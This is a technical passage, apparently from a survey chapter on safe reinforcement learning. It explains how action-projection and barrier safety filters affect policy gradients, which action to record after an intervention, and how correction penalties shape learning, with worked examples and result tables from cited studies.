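For several flat constraints, Gros and colleagues write the matrix as N·Nᵀ, where the columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that run along every active constraint. No such vector exists at a corner like this one. The paper also gives a formula for curved constraints. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal lies 3 units from its centre, moving the proposal sideways moves the executed action only a third as far, so D also shrinks the gradient along the boundary to a third. The gradient gets weaker as proposals get further out.

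### Exact derivatives and learned ones

A deterministic filter makes a proposal worth exactly as much as the action that replaces it:

Q_env(s, a) = Q(s, f(s, a)).

Differentiating the right-hand side gives D · ∇u Q, the same expression as in the policy placement. So with perfect critics, the two placements give a deterministic policy the same gradient and lose the same information.

With a trained critic, the two placements differ. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic's errors near the boundary can leave a slope that leads back to the safe set, as explained earlier. If it is part of the policy, however, the flatness is in D, which the software calculates exactly. D multiplies whatever slope the critic supplies, so no error in the critic can restore the missing direction.

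*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* illustrates this with the frozen-state tests described earlier. With the filter treated as part of the policy, learning on the drone made no progress perpendicular to the boundary and never reached the best action. On the navigation task, it got stuck at a corner of the safe set, although it had lined up with the best safe action when the filter was treated as part of the environment.

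Leaving D out and applying the critic's slope directly to the proposal gives the biased update that Gros and colleagues warn against. This update would work in the two-rotor example, because the slope (−1.4, −0.2) at the executed action points straight at the best action. The bias matters partly because a network uses the same weights in every state, so a change that makes no difference where the filter overrides the policy can lower the return in other states.

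### Where the placements agree

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. In both cases, the agent proposes an action based on the state, and the filter determines which action is executed, so a policy with the same weights gets the same return. Treating the filter as part of the environment also leaves every safe policy available, since the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it.

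The theorem describes the best policy, not whether an algorithm will find it. For one group of algorithms, however, the paper proves something much stronger, which is that the two placements produce identical updates at every iteration. These algorithms use a random policy and a critic that values states rather than actions. A2C is the paper's example. It estimates the advantage of an action from a series of surprises,

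δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s),

which it adds up with decreasing weights over the following steps. The formula contains the reward and two states but no action, so it gives the same number whether the programmer regards the proposal or the executed action as the policy's choice.

The other half of the update is the slope of the logarithm of an action's probability. As discussed earlier in connection with spikes at the boundary, Gros and colleagues showed that the correct slope under projection is that of the proposal. The policy placement therefore also uses the proposal, so every term in the two updates matches. If both versions start with the same weights and random numbers, they produce the same networks throughout training.

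This update contains no D, so the zero-gradient problem doesn't arise, although a flat advantage can still slow learning. Gros and colleagues extend the result to predictive filters, provided the filter's planning objective doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

The proof of identical updates doesn't cover PPO or SAC. PPO usually has the same kind of critic and advantage estimate as A2C, so the argument should also apply to PPO if it calculates its probabilities from the proposed actions. SAC's critic takes an action as input, so its updates could differ depending on whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or of the policy.

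### Four tasks, two algorithms

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* compared the placements on the four tasks mentioned earlier. The researchers trained each version seven times and tested each result with ten random seeds. They tuned the algorithms' settings without a filter and used the same settings for every filtered version.

For A2C, the two placements gave the same average return to two decimal places on all four tasks, as expected from the proof. They did not for TD3, which has a deterministic policy. The last column shows how many times longer 10,000 training steps took with the filter in the policy than with it in the environment.

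| Task | Return with TD3, environment placement | Return with TD3, policy placement | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.52 | −10.52 | 6.0 |
| Drone | −49.43 | −66.34 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.20 | −51.33 | 3.6 |
| Energy | −16.11 | −26.45 | 12.3 |

Treating the filter as part of the policy worked slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks. On those three, several runs with the filter in the policy never converged, which explains much of the gap in the averages and the wide spread of the results. On energy management, for example, the standard deviation was 19.25, compared with 8.81 when the filter was treated as part of the environment.

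The policy also kept proposing unsafe actions when the filter was part of the environment. On the drone task, the filter corrected about 194 actions per episode, compared with almost 200 when it was part of the policy. The advantage of the environment placement was that the corrected actions earned a better return.

Treating the filter as part of the policy takes longer because training has to solve projection problems during the updates as well as while the agent acts, and has to differentiate the solutions. Navigation took the least time because its filter only checks whether one action lies in a known set. On the other tasks, the filter must check that a whole set of possible next states lies inside the safe set. The researchers expect faster software to narrow the gap. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions (2026)*, which trains controllers with barrier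 filters as layers, still describes integrating such filters efficiently and reliably as a central challenge.

### Repairing the gradient with a distance loss

When the filter is treated as part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. This can't fix the problem when the filter is treated as part of the policy, because D removes the same direction from the critic's gradient whatever reward the critic has learned to predict, so the correction has to reach the policy without passing through the filter.

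The simplest one adds a loss for each sampled state, equal to the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action:

loss = w · ‖a − u‖².

The gradient of this loss with respect to the proposal is 2w·(a − u), which points straight out from the boundary, so reducing the loss moves the proposal along the direction that D blocks.

In the two-rotor example, the policy got stuck proposing (1.7, 1.3) while the filter executed (1.2, 0.8), an excess of 0.5 on each rotor. With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update removes 20% of the excess, so it falls to 0.4 and then to 0.32. The pull weakens as the proposal approaches the boundary and is zero there. The proposal ends up at (1.2, 0.8), but the reward is still −0.32.

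If the proposal moved slightly inside the safe set, D would become the identity matrix and the critic's full slope would take the proposal to the best action. A large step, or an update for another state, might move it across the boundary. The distance loss never does, because it compares only the current proposal with the current correction.

### Repairing it with a second critic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proposes training a separate penalty critic, which estimates the discounted sum of all future corrections. It takes the proposal as input and learns from the target

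y = w · ‖a − u‖² + γ · Q_pen(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's next proposal. The policy update subtracts the slope of this critic from the usual one:

∇θ J = average of [ ∇θ π(s) · D · ∇u Q(s, u) − ∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q_pen(s, a) ].

The second term contains no D, so it can move the proposal in any direction. It can also move the proposal past the boundary, because an action that needs no correction now may still make a correction likely at the next step.

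In the car example from the previous section, at 6 m/s and 4 metres from the wall, braking at −1.6 m/s² is just safe, but a tenth of a second later full braking is the only safe action. If the next proposal again comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the expected squared correction is about 17, compared with about 0.8 if the car had braked fully at first. The distance loss is zero for both initial actions, but the penalty critic assigns a better value to the harder braking. It therefore moves the policy into the interior, where the task critic's full slope is available.

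The same pull is unwelcome when the best action lies on the boundary, as it usually does in the navigation task. The results with TD3 fit this pattern. The researchers tried four values of w from 0.1 to 2, and the ranges run from the best to the worst of the four average returns:

| Task | Policy placement, no repair | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −10.52 | −8.06 to −8.77 | −7.47 to −9.57 |
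| Drone | −66.34 | −49.34 to −66.87 | −44.34 to −62.52 |
| Navigation | −51.33 | −26.10 to −28.90 | −31.02 to −42.04 |
| Energy | −26.45 | −13.57 to −21.60 | −12.59 to −14.59 |

Both repairs, the penalty critic and the distance loss, helped at almost every weight. With each at its best, the penalty critic did better on three tasks and the distance loss did better on navigation. Neither added much computing time to treating the filter as part of the policy.

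The repaired policy placement beats the plain environment placement only at some weights. On the drone, the penalty critic did so only at w = 2, the highest value tested, and the filter still corrected about 135 actions per episode. On navigation, it did so only at the two lowest weights. An engineer who doesn't have time to test several weights has good reason to choose the environment placement, which the paper calls a strong baseline. In a simulator, the hours saved could also go toward more training steps. The repaired policy placement is more attractive when interactions are hard to collect, as on a physical robot.

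The repairs also apply to A2C, where a penalty critic should be equivalent to a reward penalty because the update again depends only on state values. The distance loss acts on the mean of the policy's distribution and can give a different result. The paper concludes that penalties usually work better, and its figures for the drone support this. On navigation, the penalty critic did better at the lowest weight and the distance loss at the other three. The most striking exception is the pendulum, where the distance loss raised the return from −177.09 to between −8.02 and −7.06 at every weight, while the penalty critic's best result was −24.58. The published figures for the distance loss on the energy task are identical to those for TD3, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used in this comparison.

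### Avoiding the derivative altogether

Lin and colleagues removed the filter's derivative from the update instead of repairing it. Their method uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a way of optimising within a set by repeatedly moving part of the way towards one of its points. For each sampled state, it works as follows:

1. Project the proposal to get a safe action u.
2. Calculate the critic's slope at u.
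3. Find the point c of the safe set that lies furthest in the direction of that slope.
4. Set a reference action u + α·(c − u), where α is a fraction such as 0.1.
5. Adjust the policy's weights so that its proposal moves towards the reference action.

The last step treats the reference action as a fixed target, as in ordinary supervised learning, so no gradient has to pass back through the projection. In the two-rotor example, suppose thrust also can't be negative. The filter changes the proposal (2, 1) to u = (1.5, 0.5), where the slope is (−1.4, −0.2). The safe point furthest in that direction is (0, 0). With α = 0.1, the reference action is (1.35, 0.45), which is inside the safe set, so the policy learns to reduce the total thrust. The method also works at a corner, where D would be zero.

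Lin and colleagues prove that, for a small problem in which the policy stores a separate action for each state, the policy never gets worse and approaches a point where no small move within the safe set would improve it. That point may be only a local optimum, and the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

They tested the network version with DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, using five random seeds. One comparison method used OptLayer, a differentiable projection layer from 2018. Another projected actions but ignored the projection when updating the policy. The average returns were:

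| Task | Projection ignored in the update | OptLayer | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing 150 bicycles among 5 stations | −16,123 | −16,686 | −15,132 |
| Routing traffic through a network | 1,514 | 1,668 | 13,771 |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | −11.15 | −7.25 | −4.76 |
| Running with a six-joint robot | 2,747 | 1,399 | 6,513 |

On the bicycle task, where the policy made almost no progress, they also measured the gradient on both sides of OptLayer. It was never zero at the executed action but was close to zero at the proposed action for most of training, which is direct evidence that the projection layer was blocking it.

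The large gains over the first method are weaker evidence about treating the filter as part of the environment. That method trained its critic on executed actions but computed the critic's gradient at unsafe proposals, where it had no training data. A proper version would train and evaluate the critic on proposed actions, and the experiments didn't test one.

The Frank-Wolfe policy also learned to propose fewer actions that the filter had to correct. On the running robot, where the constraint capped the total power of the joints, only 3% of its proposals broke the limit, while PPO and SAC broke it on more than 75% of steps. The method needs a convex safe set and must solve two small optimisation problems for every sampled state, but it doesn't have to differentiate either of them.

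### When the simulator is differentiable too

Some newer algorithms can't treat the filter as an unknown part of the environment, because they differentiate the environment itself. They train in a simulator whose physics equations have derivatives, so the software can calculate directly how a small change in an action would change later rewards. Walter and colleagues write the effect of a proposal on the reward r as

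∂r/∂a = [ ∂r/∂u + ∂r/∂s′ · ∂s′/∂u ] · D.

The bracket contains the action's direct effect on the reward and its effect through the next state, and both have to pass through D. If the whole gradient points straight out from the boundary, the optimisation stays stuck indefinitely.

Walter and colleagues tried two filters, a projection with the distance loss and the ray mask from the previous section. The ray mask's D has full rank wherever its derivative exists, except in a tiny region around the centre of the safe set. However, the mask shrinks the gradient along the ray and changes safe actions as well as unsafe ones, so they tested several modifications.

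One option is to replace D with the identity matrix during the update, which is faster and passes the full gradient. This gradient points in the right direction if the action with the highest reward is safe. If that action is unsafe, the policy converges to the point where the line from the centre of the safe set to that action crosses the boundary, which is generally not the best safe action.

Another modification changes the mask so that it hardly alters safe actions. Instead of shrinking every distance from the centre by the same proportion, it applies a curve (the hyperbolic tangent) that is almost straight near the centre and levels off outside the safe set. For the car, whose safe range runs from −5 to −1.6 m/s², the two masks compare as follows:

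| Proposal | Executed, original ray mask | Executed, curved ray mask | Share of gradient passed, original | Share passed, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (safe) | −3.2 | −3.0 | 20% | 97% |
| +1 (unsafe) | −2.4 | −1.6 | 20% | 2.5% |

The curved mask handles safe proposals much better, but far outside the safe set it behaves almost like a projection and passes almost as little gradient. Full rank guarantees only that the gradient isn't exactly zero. Walter and colleagues therefore suggest combining the curved mask with the distance loss.

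They tested the filters with ten random seeds on pendulum, drone and energy tasks, using short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which differentiates through a limited number of simulated steps and uses a critic to estimate the return beyond them. They report that training with the filters matched or improved on unfiltered training in both final return and the number of interactions needed. They excluded runs that failed to converge from the average returns and counted them separately, so both figures are needed to judge a filter that can leave a policy stuck.

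Such failures can also have causes other than the filter. Without a filter, SHAC still did much worse than PPO on the energy task, and one of its pendulum runs learned nothing useful. Walter and colleagues attribute the poor energy result to random variation in the task, which probably disrupts gradients calculated through the simulator.

### Training the filter's settings as well

When training optimises the whole system, it can adjust the filter as well as the controller. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) optimise a controller and parts of its barrier filter together, using simulated runs of the combined system. They address a problem that can arise even when the controller works well without the filter. For example, a robot may stop in front of an obstacle because the filter keeps cancelling the controller's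 commands to move forward.

The method removed such unwanted resting points in simulated obstacle-avoidance problems while keeping the system in the safe set. It also keeps the unfiltered controller stable throughout training. So far it covers only linear systems with linear controllers, which are much simpler than a neural network policy on a walking robot.

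## Which action to record for learning

After an intervention, the programmer has to decide which action to store with the reward and the next state. The choice determines what the critic estimates and also affects the policy update. With an on-policy algorithm, the wrong choice can push the policy away from the safe set.

### What the learner can infer from each record

Suppose the car is again moving at 6 m/s with 4 metres to the wall. The policy proposes a = +1 m/s², and a fallback controller executes u = −5 m/s². The reward r and the next state s′ both result from full braking. The programmer has several options:

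| Record | Contents | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (s, a, r, s′) | Proposing +1 here makes the car brake fully |
| Executed action | (s, u, r, s′) | Applying −5 here makes the car brake fully; nothing about +1 |
| Two records | (s, a, r, s′) and (s, u, r, s′) | Both of the above |
| One record with both actions | (s, a, u, r, s′) | The filter changes +1 to −5 here, with this result |
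| Executed action plus a simulation | (s, u, r, s′) and (s, a, r̂, ŝ′) | What braking did, and what +1 would have done without the filter |

In the last row, r̂ and ŝ′ are the simulated reward and next state.

With most filters, a record of the proposed action and a record of the executed action both describe the filtered environment correctly, because the filter leaves safe actions alone. If the policy had proposed −5, the car would have braked in the same way. An off-policy algorithm can therefore learn from both records.

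A continuous mask is different because it changes safe actions too. For this car, the box mask described earlier turns a proposal of −3 into −4.3 and a proposal of −4.3 into −4.8. A record that pairs −4.3 with the outcome of applying −4.3 is wrong about what happens when the policy proposes −4.3. Krasowski and colleagues therefore record only the proposal when they use a mask. With a discrete mask, the proposed and applied actions are the same, because the policy can choose only safe actions.

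Their survey compares 17 general-purpose replacement and projection methods. Eleven record the proposed action, six of those with a penalty, and only two record the executed action.

### Why off-policy algorithms can use executed actions

An off-policy critic that learns from executed actions moves its estimate Q(s, u) towards the target

r + γ · Q(s′, u′),

where u′ is the action the filtered policy would take in the next state. The reward and next state are the true consequences of u, so the target is valid whether the policy, the filter or a human driver chose u. The probability that the current policy would choose u doesn't appear anywhere. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that an off-policy algorithm can treat the filter as an expert and learn from its actions.

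As with the mask in DQN, the programmer still has to filter the next action in the target. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to do this with SAC. Its method stores both the proposed and the executed action in each record, and trains the critic on the executed one. For the target, it samples a proposal from the current policy, filters it and evaluates the critic at the filtered action. It calculates SAC's bonus for randomness from the probability of the proposal, which avoids the spikes that projection creates in the distribution of executed actions. The method also penalises the policy for unsafe proposals.

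However, recording executed actions can leave the critic with narrow data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem in a learned filter, whose critic trains on the actions of a cautious safety policy. If that policy never picks up a bag, for example, the critic has almost no data on dragging the bag along a table, even though the deployed filter must evaluate that kind of action.

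### Why on-policy algorithms can go wrong

The simple gradient estimator from the one-dimensional example shows why on-policy algorithms need data from the current policy. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with the advantage A in place of the reward, it is

gradient with respect to μ = average of [ A · (recorded action − μ) / σ² ],

The fraction measures how strongly the recorded action affects the mean. The mean moves towards the recorded action if A is positive and away from it if A is negative.

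Suppose the car's policy has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier comparison of filters. The fallback action of −5 is four standard deviations from the mean, where the policy's probability density is about 3,000 times lower than at the mean. The policy would propose −5 or harder braking about once in 32,000 attempts. But about 73% of its proposals are unsafe, and the filter replaces each of them with −5, so if the programmer records executed actions, that share of the records contains exactly −5.

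Now suppose full braking costs the car one unit of return compared with any safe proposal. The policy should therefore learn to brake a little harder on its own, so that the filter intervenes less. With a perfect critic, the terms of the gradient are:

| Type of step | Share of records | Advantage | Average pull, proposals recorded | Average pull, executed actions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
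| Safe proposal | 27% | +0.73 | −1.21 | −1.21 |
| Intervention | 73% | −0.27 | +0.46 | −4 |
| Resulting gradient | | | −0.33 | +0.55 |

Recording the proposed actions gives a gradient of −0.33, which moves the policy's mean towards the safe set, while recording the executed actions gives +0.55, which moves it towards the throttle. In the second case, the update moves the mean away from braking because full braking did give a poor result, even though the policy never proposed it. The filter then has to intervene more often.

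Errors in the critic make this worse. When the record contains proposals, the pulls average zero, so an error that affects every action in a state equally doesn't change the average gradient. When it contains executed actions, the pulls average −3.2. If the critic then overestimates the state by 0.1, every advantage is 0.1 too low and the gradient gains 0.32 in the direction of the throttle. At a mean of +2, the average pull is −7, so the same error adds 0.7, more than twice as much. A policy that starts to drift away from the fallback action can therefore drift faster and faster.

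PPO limits how far a single batch can move the policy. It compares each recorded action's probability before and after the update, and a record usually stops affecting the update once that probability has changed by about 20% in the favoured direction. In this example, raising the mean by 0.055 reaches the limit for an action of −5, compared with 0.2 for an action one standard deviation below the mean. The limit slows the drift but doesn't reverse it, and the next batch measures the limit from the new policy.

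Reweighting, the standard correction for data that the policy didn't generate itself, weights each record by the action's probability under the policy divided by the probability that the system executes it. If a discrete policy brakes 20% of the time and the filter raises this to 70%, each braking record gets a weight of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. In the continuous example, the policy has zero probability of proposing exactly −5, so every intervention gets a weight of zero and the algorithm discards it.

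The effect also depends on the filter. If it projected unsafe proposals to −1.6 instead, recording executed actions would give a gradient of −0.12, which is too weak but has the right sign. If full braking earned more than the safe proposals, the gradient would be −0.55, and the policy would learn to imitate the fallback controller. That could be useful if someone later removes the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore state that on-policy algorithms must record the action the policy proposed. This is compatible with the textbook advice to train the critic on executed actions, because PPO's critic usually takes no action as input.

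### Results by type of record

Krasowski and colleagues compared the choices of which action to record in the benchmark described earlier. In training curves averaged over five algorithms, recording the executed action helped under projection but hurt under random replacement. They suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the policy is less likely to have produced the substitute itself.

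Their tests of the finished quadrotor policies show a clearer split between algorithms. Each cell gives the average reward and the intervention rate, without a correction penalty:

| Algorithm | Random replacement, proposal recorded | Random replacement, executed action recorded | Projection, proposal recorded | Projection, executed action recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39, 23% | −0.43, 86% | −0.31, 47% | −0.44, 68% |
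| PPO, discrete | −0.13, 2% | −0.42, 82% | −0.34, 46% | −0.44, 74% |
| TD3 | −0.19, 12% | −0.18, 7% | −0.25, 26% | −0.21, 28% |
| DQN | −0.05, 0% | −0.07, 1% | −0.09, 12% | −0.06, 0% |
| SAC | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.20, 52% | −0.19, 49% |

Recording executed actions made PPO worse with both filters. The standard deviations of its results were at most 0.02, so PPO seems to have failed in much the same way every time. For the three off-policy algorithms, recording the executed action raised the average reward under projection from −0.18 to −0.15 and made no real difference under random replacement. The gain under projection may come from avoiding the flat critic that results from recording aliased proposals.

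Over all five algorithms, the drop in PPO's reward outweighs that gain, and the average reward under projection falls from −0.24 to −0.27. The finished policies therefore don't support a general rule that recording executed actions helps under projection. The pendulum results don't either, since recording executed actions there lowered continuous PPO's reward from −0.06 to −1.14 under projection, but only from −0.07 to −0.13 under random replacement.

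Storing two records after each intervention, one with the executed action and one with a penalised proposal, did not solve the problem. Discrete PPO with random replacement scored −0.38 when it learned from both records, compared with −0.13 from proposals alone. Krasowski and colleagues recommend learning from executed actions only when the algorithm is off-policy.

### PPO failures on the pendulum and in docking

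Hamilton and colleagues found the same split between PPO and SAC in the large study described earlier. When they recorded the executed action for PPO, they also stored that action's probability under the policy, so the record looked as if the policy had chosen it. These results are with the filter on and without a penalty:

| Task | Algorithm | Trained without a filter | Proposal recorded | Executed action recorded |
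|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, return | PPO | 988 | 988 | 851 |
| Pendulum, return | SAC | 983 | 984 | 985 |
| 2D docking with late switching, success | PPO | 59.6% | 85.3% | 0% |
| 2D docking with early correction, success | PPO | 61.0% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2D docking with late switching, success | SAC | 1.7% | 3.8% | 5.8% |

The docking filters in the table are the explicit versions. Without the filter, the PPO pendulum policy trained on executed actions kept the pendulum within its limits for an average of only 65 of 200 steps, and its return fell to 307.

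The settings for PPO on the pendulum list a discount factor of 0, so the agent counted only the immediate reward. The choice of which action to record still mattered, because the agent earned 988 with the same settings when its proposed actions were recorded. But the result doesn't show how large the effect would be for an agent that also counts future rewards. The problem isn't limited to a discount factor of 0, since the docking runs used about 0.99 and failed completely.

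In the docking task, the filter intervened on almost every step. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that these interventions stopped PPO from exploring alternatives. The size of the corrections also suggests runaway drift. The average correction was 12.8 with late switching, compared with 0.9 when the record contained the policy's proposals. Thrust was limited to between −1 and 1 in each direction, so two permitted actions can differ by at most about 2.8. With late switching, the proposals must therefore have moved far outside the permitted range, as we would expect from the car example.

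SAC's results are less informative than they look. On the pendulum, even the SAC policies trained without a filter needed fewer than one intervention every three episodes, so after the early stages of training, the choice of which action to record may have changed few records. In docking, SAC rarely succeeded.

### When executed actions fail off-policy

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report a failure that off-policy learning did not prevent. They trained pendulum controllers with DDPG, which is off-policy, and with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an on-policy predecessor of PPO. In one version of the training, they recorded the backup controller's action after an intervention and continued the episode. In the other, they recorded the unsafe proposed action with a large negative reward, then let the backup controller end the episode safely.

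After a million training steps, they tested each policy from 1,000 random starting states and stopped a run as soon as the policy proposed an action from which the backup might not recover. Policies trained on the backup's actions proposed such an action in every run, regardless of the training algorithm, while those trained on penalised proposals never did.

The critic's lack of data on unsafe proposals may explain DDPG's failure. But the two versions also differed in the penalty and in when the episode ended, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of which action was recorded. It also measured only whether the policies still needed the filter. A policy that proposes unsafe actions in every run might still earn a good return with the filter on.

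### Simulating the blocked action

Phan and colleagues also designed a way to learn from a blocked action by simulating its result. While the backup controller runs the machine, the neural network keeps proposing actions that the machine doesn't execute. A simulator applies each proposed action for one time step, and the algorithm stores the action with the simulated next state and reward. The algorithm excludes the backup's actions from the training data because imitating them could make the network perform worse. Once the retrained network seems unlikely to trigger another intervention soon, it regains control.

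This requires a model that can predict the next state and reward. A filter that checks the proposed action by simulating it already predicts the next state. With other filters, the engineer may have to build the model separately, and the model's errors enter the training data.

A single simulated step may also be too short to reveal the danger. If the car at 6 m/s and 4 metres from the wall accelerates at +1 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it reaches 6.1 m/s with 3.4 metres left. It now needs 3.7 metres to stop, so even with full braking it will hit the wall almost 0.9 seconds later. The simulated step records only that the car moved a little closer to the wall, and the agent may even earn a reward for that. The critic would have to estimate the value of the new state, but the filter has kept the agent out of such states. Phan and colleagues deal with this by giving every action that fails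 the safety check a fixed negative reward.

They tested online retraining on a rover that had to cross a field of obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. They report that it made the controllers safer without reducing performance too much. Retraining worked better when they added noise to the simulated proposals and collected records at every step, including steps when the network was in control. It was also more stable when they kept the network's original training data and gradually replaced it with new records.

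The work described so far uses networks that had already learned their task. Hamilton and colleagues also describe a version for training from scratch, which would store the executed action with its real outcome and the blocked action with its simulated outcome. They expected the extra data to speed up learning but left the experiment for future work, and their design so far suits only off-policy algorithms. Damare, Roy and colleagues apply the neural simplex design to a small power grid in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022). They prefer to record the backup controller's action, which requires neither a simulation nor a model of the grid.

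### Keeping rare unsafe records in use

Some recent work changes how often the algorithm reuses a record, rather than which action the record contains. As a policy improves behind a filter, new unsafe records become rare, so unsafe records make up a shrinking share of each training batch drawn from a single large buffer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps two buffers, one for safe records and one for those that contain or lead to a violation. Its safety critic, which predicts the probability of staying safe over a limited number of future steps, keeps training on both. This is meant to stop the critic from forgetting old failures and rating dangerous actions as safe.

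Oversampling unsafe records makes the risk look higher than it is. Suppose 1% of new records are unsafe but the algorithm draws half of each batch from the unsafe buffer. Unless it corrects for this, a critic will learn to predict a 50% risk in a state where the true risk is 1%. A filter based on that estimate would be too cautious and might block actions the policy needs. Like FAITH, the method also needs some accidents to learn from, whether real, simulated or taken from older data.

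## Penalising interventions, and removing the filter afterwards

An agent trained behind a filter has little reason to propose safe actions, because the filter replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action. Many researchers therefore subtract a correction penalty from the training reward whenever the filter intervenes. The penalty restores much of the gradient that the filter removes and usually makes the policy less dependent on the filter. If the penalty is too large, the agent avoids safe actions that it needs.

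### Constant and proportional penalties

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give a general form that amounts to

training reward = r − w · P,

where r is the task reward, w a weight and P a measure of the intervention. With a constant penalty, P is 1 whenever the filter intervenes. With a proportional penalty, P grows with the correction, most often as the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions.

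In the one-dimensional example, the filter projects every proposal above 1 to 1, and the best action is 0.5. For a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a squared penalty adds this term to the gradient:

−2w · [(μ − 1)·Φ(−z) + σ·φ(z)], with z = (1 − μ)/σ.

The bracketed term is the average amount by which proposals exceed the limit. At μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 it is about 1.004, so a penalty with w = 1 adds −2.01 to the gradient of −0.014 that remains with the filter. The total, −2.02, is about two thirds of the gradient without a filter. A constant penalty of size c adds −c·φ(z)/σ, which is only −0.11 for c = 1.

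| Mean of the policy | No filter | Filter, no penalty | Filter, constant penalty of 1 | Filter, squared penalty with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2 | −0.075 | −0.56 | −1.16 |
| 2 | −3 | −0.014 | −0.12 | −2.02 |
| 3 | −5 | −0.00002 | −0.0003 | −4.00 |

The constant penalty helps only when noise moves some proposals across the boundary. A deterministic policy that proposes 2 would still get no gradient from a perfect critic, because proposals of 1.9 and 2.1 receive the same penalty. The squared penalty has a slope everywhere outside the safe set, and the slope gets steeper as proposals get farther from the set.

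The constant penalty is stronger close to the boundary. When the mean is exactly 1, it adds −0.80 and the squared penalty adds −0.40. The squared penalty gives a deterministic policy that proposes 1.05 a slope of only −0.1, so the policy may settle slightly outside the safe set.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine two terms. For a correction of size x in their navigation task, they add

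−x + (e^(−x²/0.25) − 1)

to the reward, multiplied by a weight. The first term has the same slope at every distance, so even tiny corrections matter. The second levels off at −1, which stops it from overwhelming the task reward.

Most of the evidence favours proportional penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several forms of penalty and got their best results with the squared one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* cites earlier work in which proportional penalties often beat constant ones.

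### How the penalty moves the best policy

A correction penalty need not change the best achievable task return. Suppose the policy is deterministic and the filter passes every safe action. Then whenever the filter replaces a proposed action, the policy could have proposed the replacement itself, with the same outcome and no penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy would never trigger the filter.

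The argument fails if the policy has to keep some noise, because then it can't choose exactly what it proposes. In the example, the best mean is where the gradient is zero:

(μ − 0.5)·Φ(z) − σ·φ(z) + w · [(μ − 1)·Φ(−z) + σ·φ(z)] = 0.

For w = 1 this simplifies to μ = 1 − Φ(z)/2. The solutions below are for noise fixed at 0.5. The average rewards exclude the penalty, and the policy keeps its noise in both tests.

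| Weight w | Best mean | Proposals the filter blocks | Average reward, filter on | Average reward, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 32% | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 22% | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| 2.9 | 0.50 | 16% | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 10% | −0.24 | −0.27 |

Without a penalty, the policy aims too high because the filter limits how much it loses by overshooting. Removing the filter doubles its loss. With a penalty weight of w = 10, the policy aims too low because it gives up task reward to keep its noise away from the limit. The two errors cancel at a weight of about 2.9, which is the best choice if the filter will be removed. If the filter stays on, every increase in the weight lowers the reward, so the best final weight is zero.

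Both errors come from the noise. If the standard deviation falls to 0.25, the best mean is 0.52 without a penalty and 0.49 at w = 10. At a standard deviation of 1, a penalty with w = 1 brings the best mean back from about 2.1 to 0.69.

Engineers often switch the noise off at deployment and execute the mean, as Yang and colleagues do. All four means in the table are below 1, so the filter would then never intervene. By contrast, a policy with a mean of 2.1 executes 1 and earns −0.25 with the filter, but executes 2.1 and earns −2.56 without it. A policy's dependence on the filter can therefore be mild or severe, according to how much noise the policy had in training.

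### Three changes to drone training

The most detailed study of penalty weights, described earlier, is by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. The drone had 5 seconds to complete the figure and chose its rotor thrusts 50 times a second. At each step it earned a reward of e^(−2d²), where d was its distance in metres from the reference point, so a perfect flight would earn 250. The limits on its position were 5% tighter than the path. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 safe starting states.

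They made three changes to ordinary training:

- Filtering actions: a predictive filter corrects the agent's actions during training.
- Penalising corrections: the agent loses reward in proportion to the squared correction.
- Safe starts: the filter checks each random starting state, and the researchers draw another if it finds no safe plan from there.

The penalty doesn't require filtered actions. The filter can calculate what it would have changed and let the original action through. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, in *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, give results for every combination, all tested with the filter on and with a penalty weight of 1 where there is a penalty:

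| Changes made | Return | Jerkiness of the controls | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Penalty | 210.0 | 6.6 | 71.6% |
| Safe starts | 213.3 | 23.4 | 73.3% |
| Penalty and safe starts | 210.9 | 6.1 | 67.4% |
| Filtered actions | 206.1 | 9.5 | 8.3% |
| Filtered actions and penalty | 208.6 | 11.1 | 8.4% |
| Filtered actions and safe starts | 211.3 | 10.9 | 0.23% |
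| All three | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |

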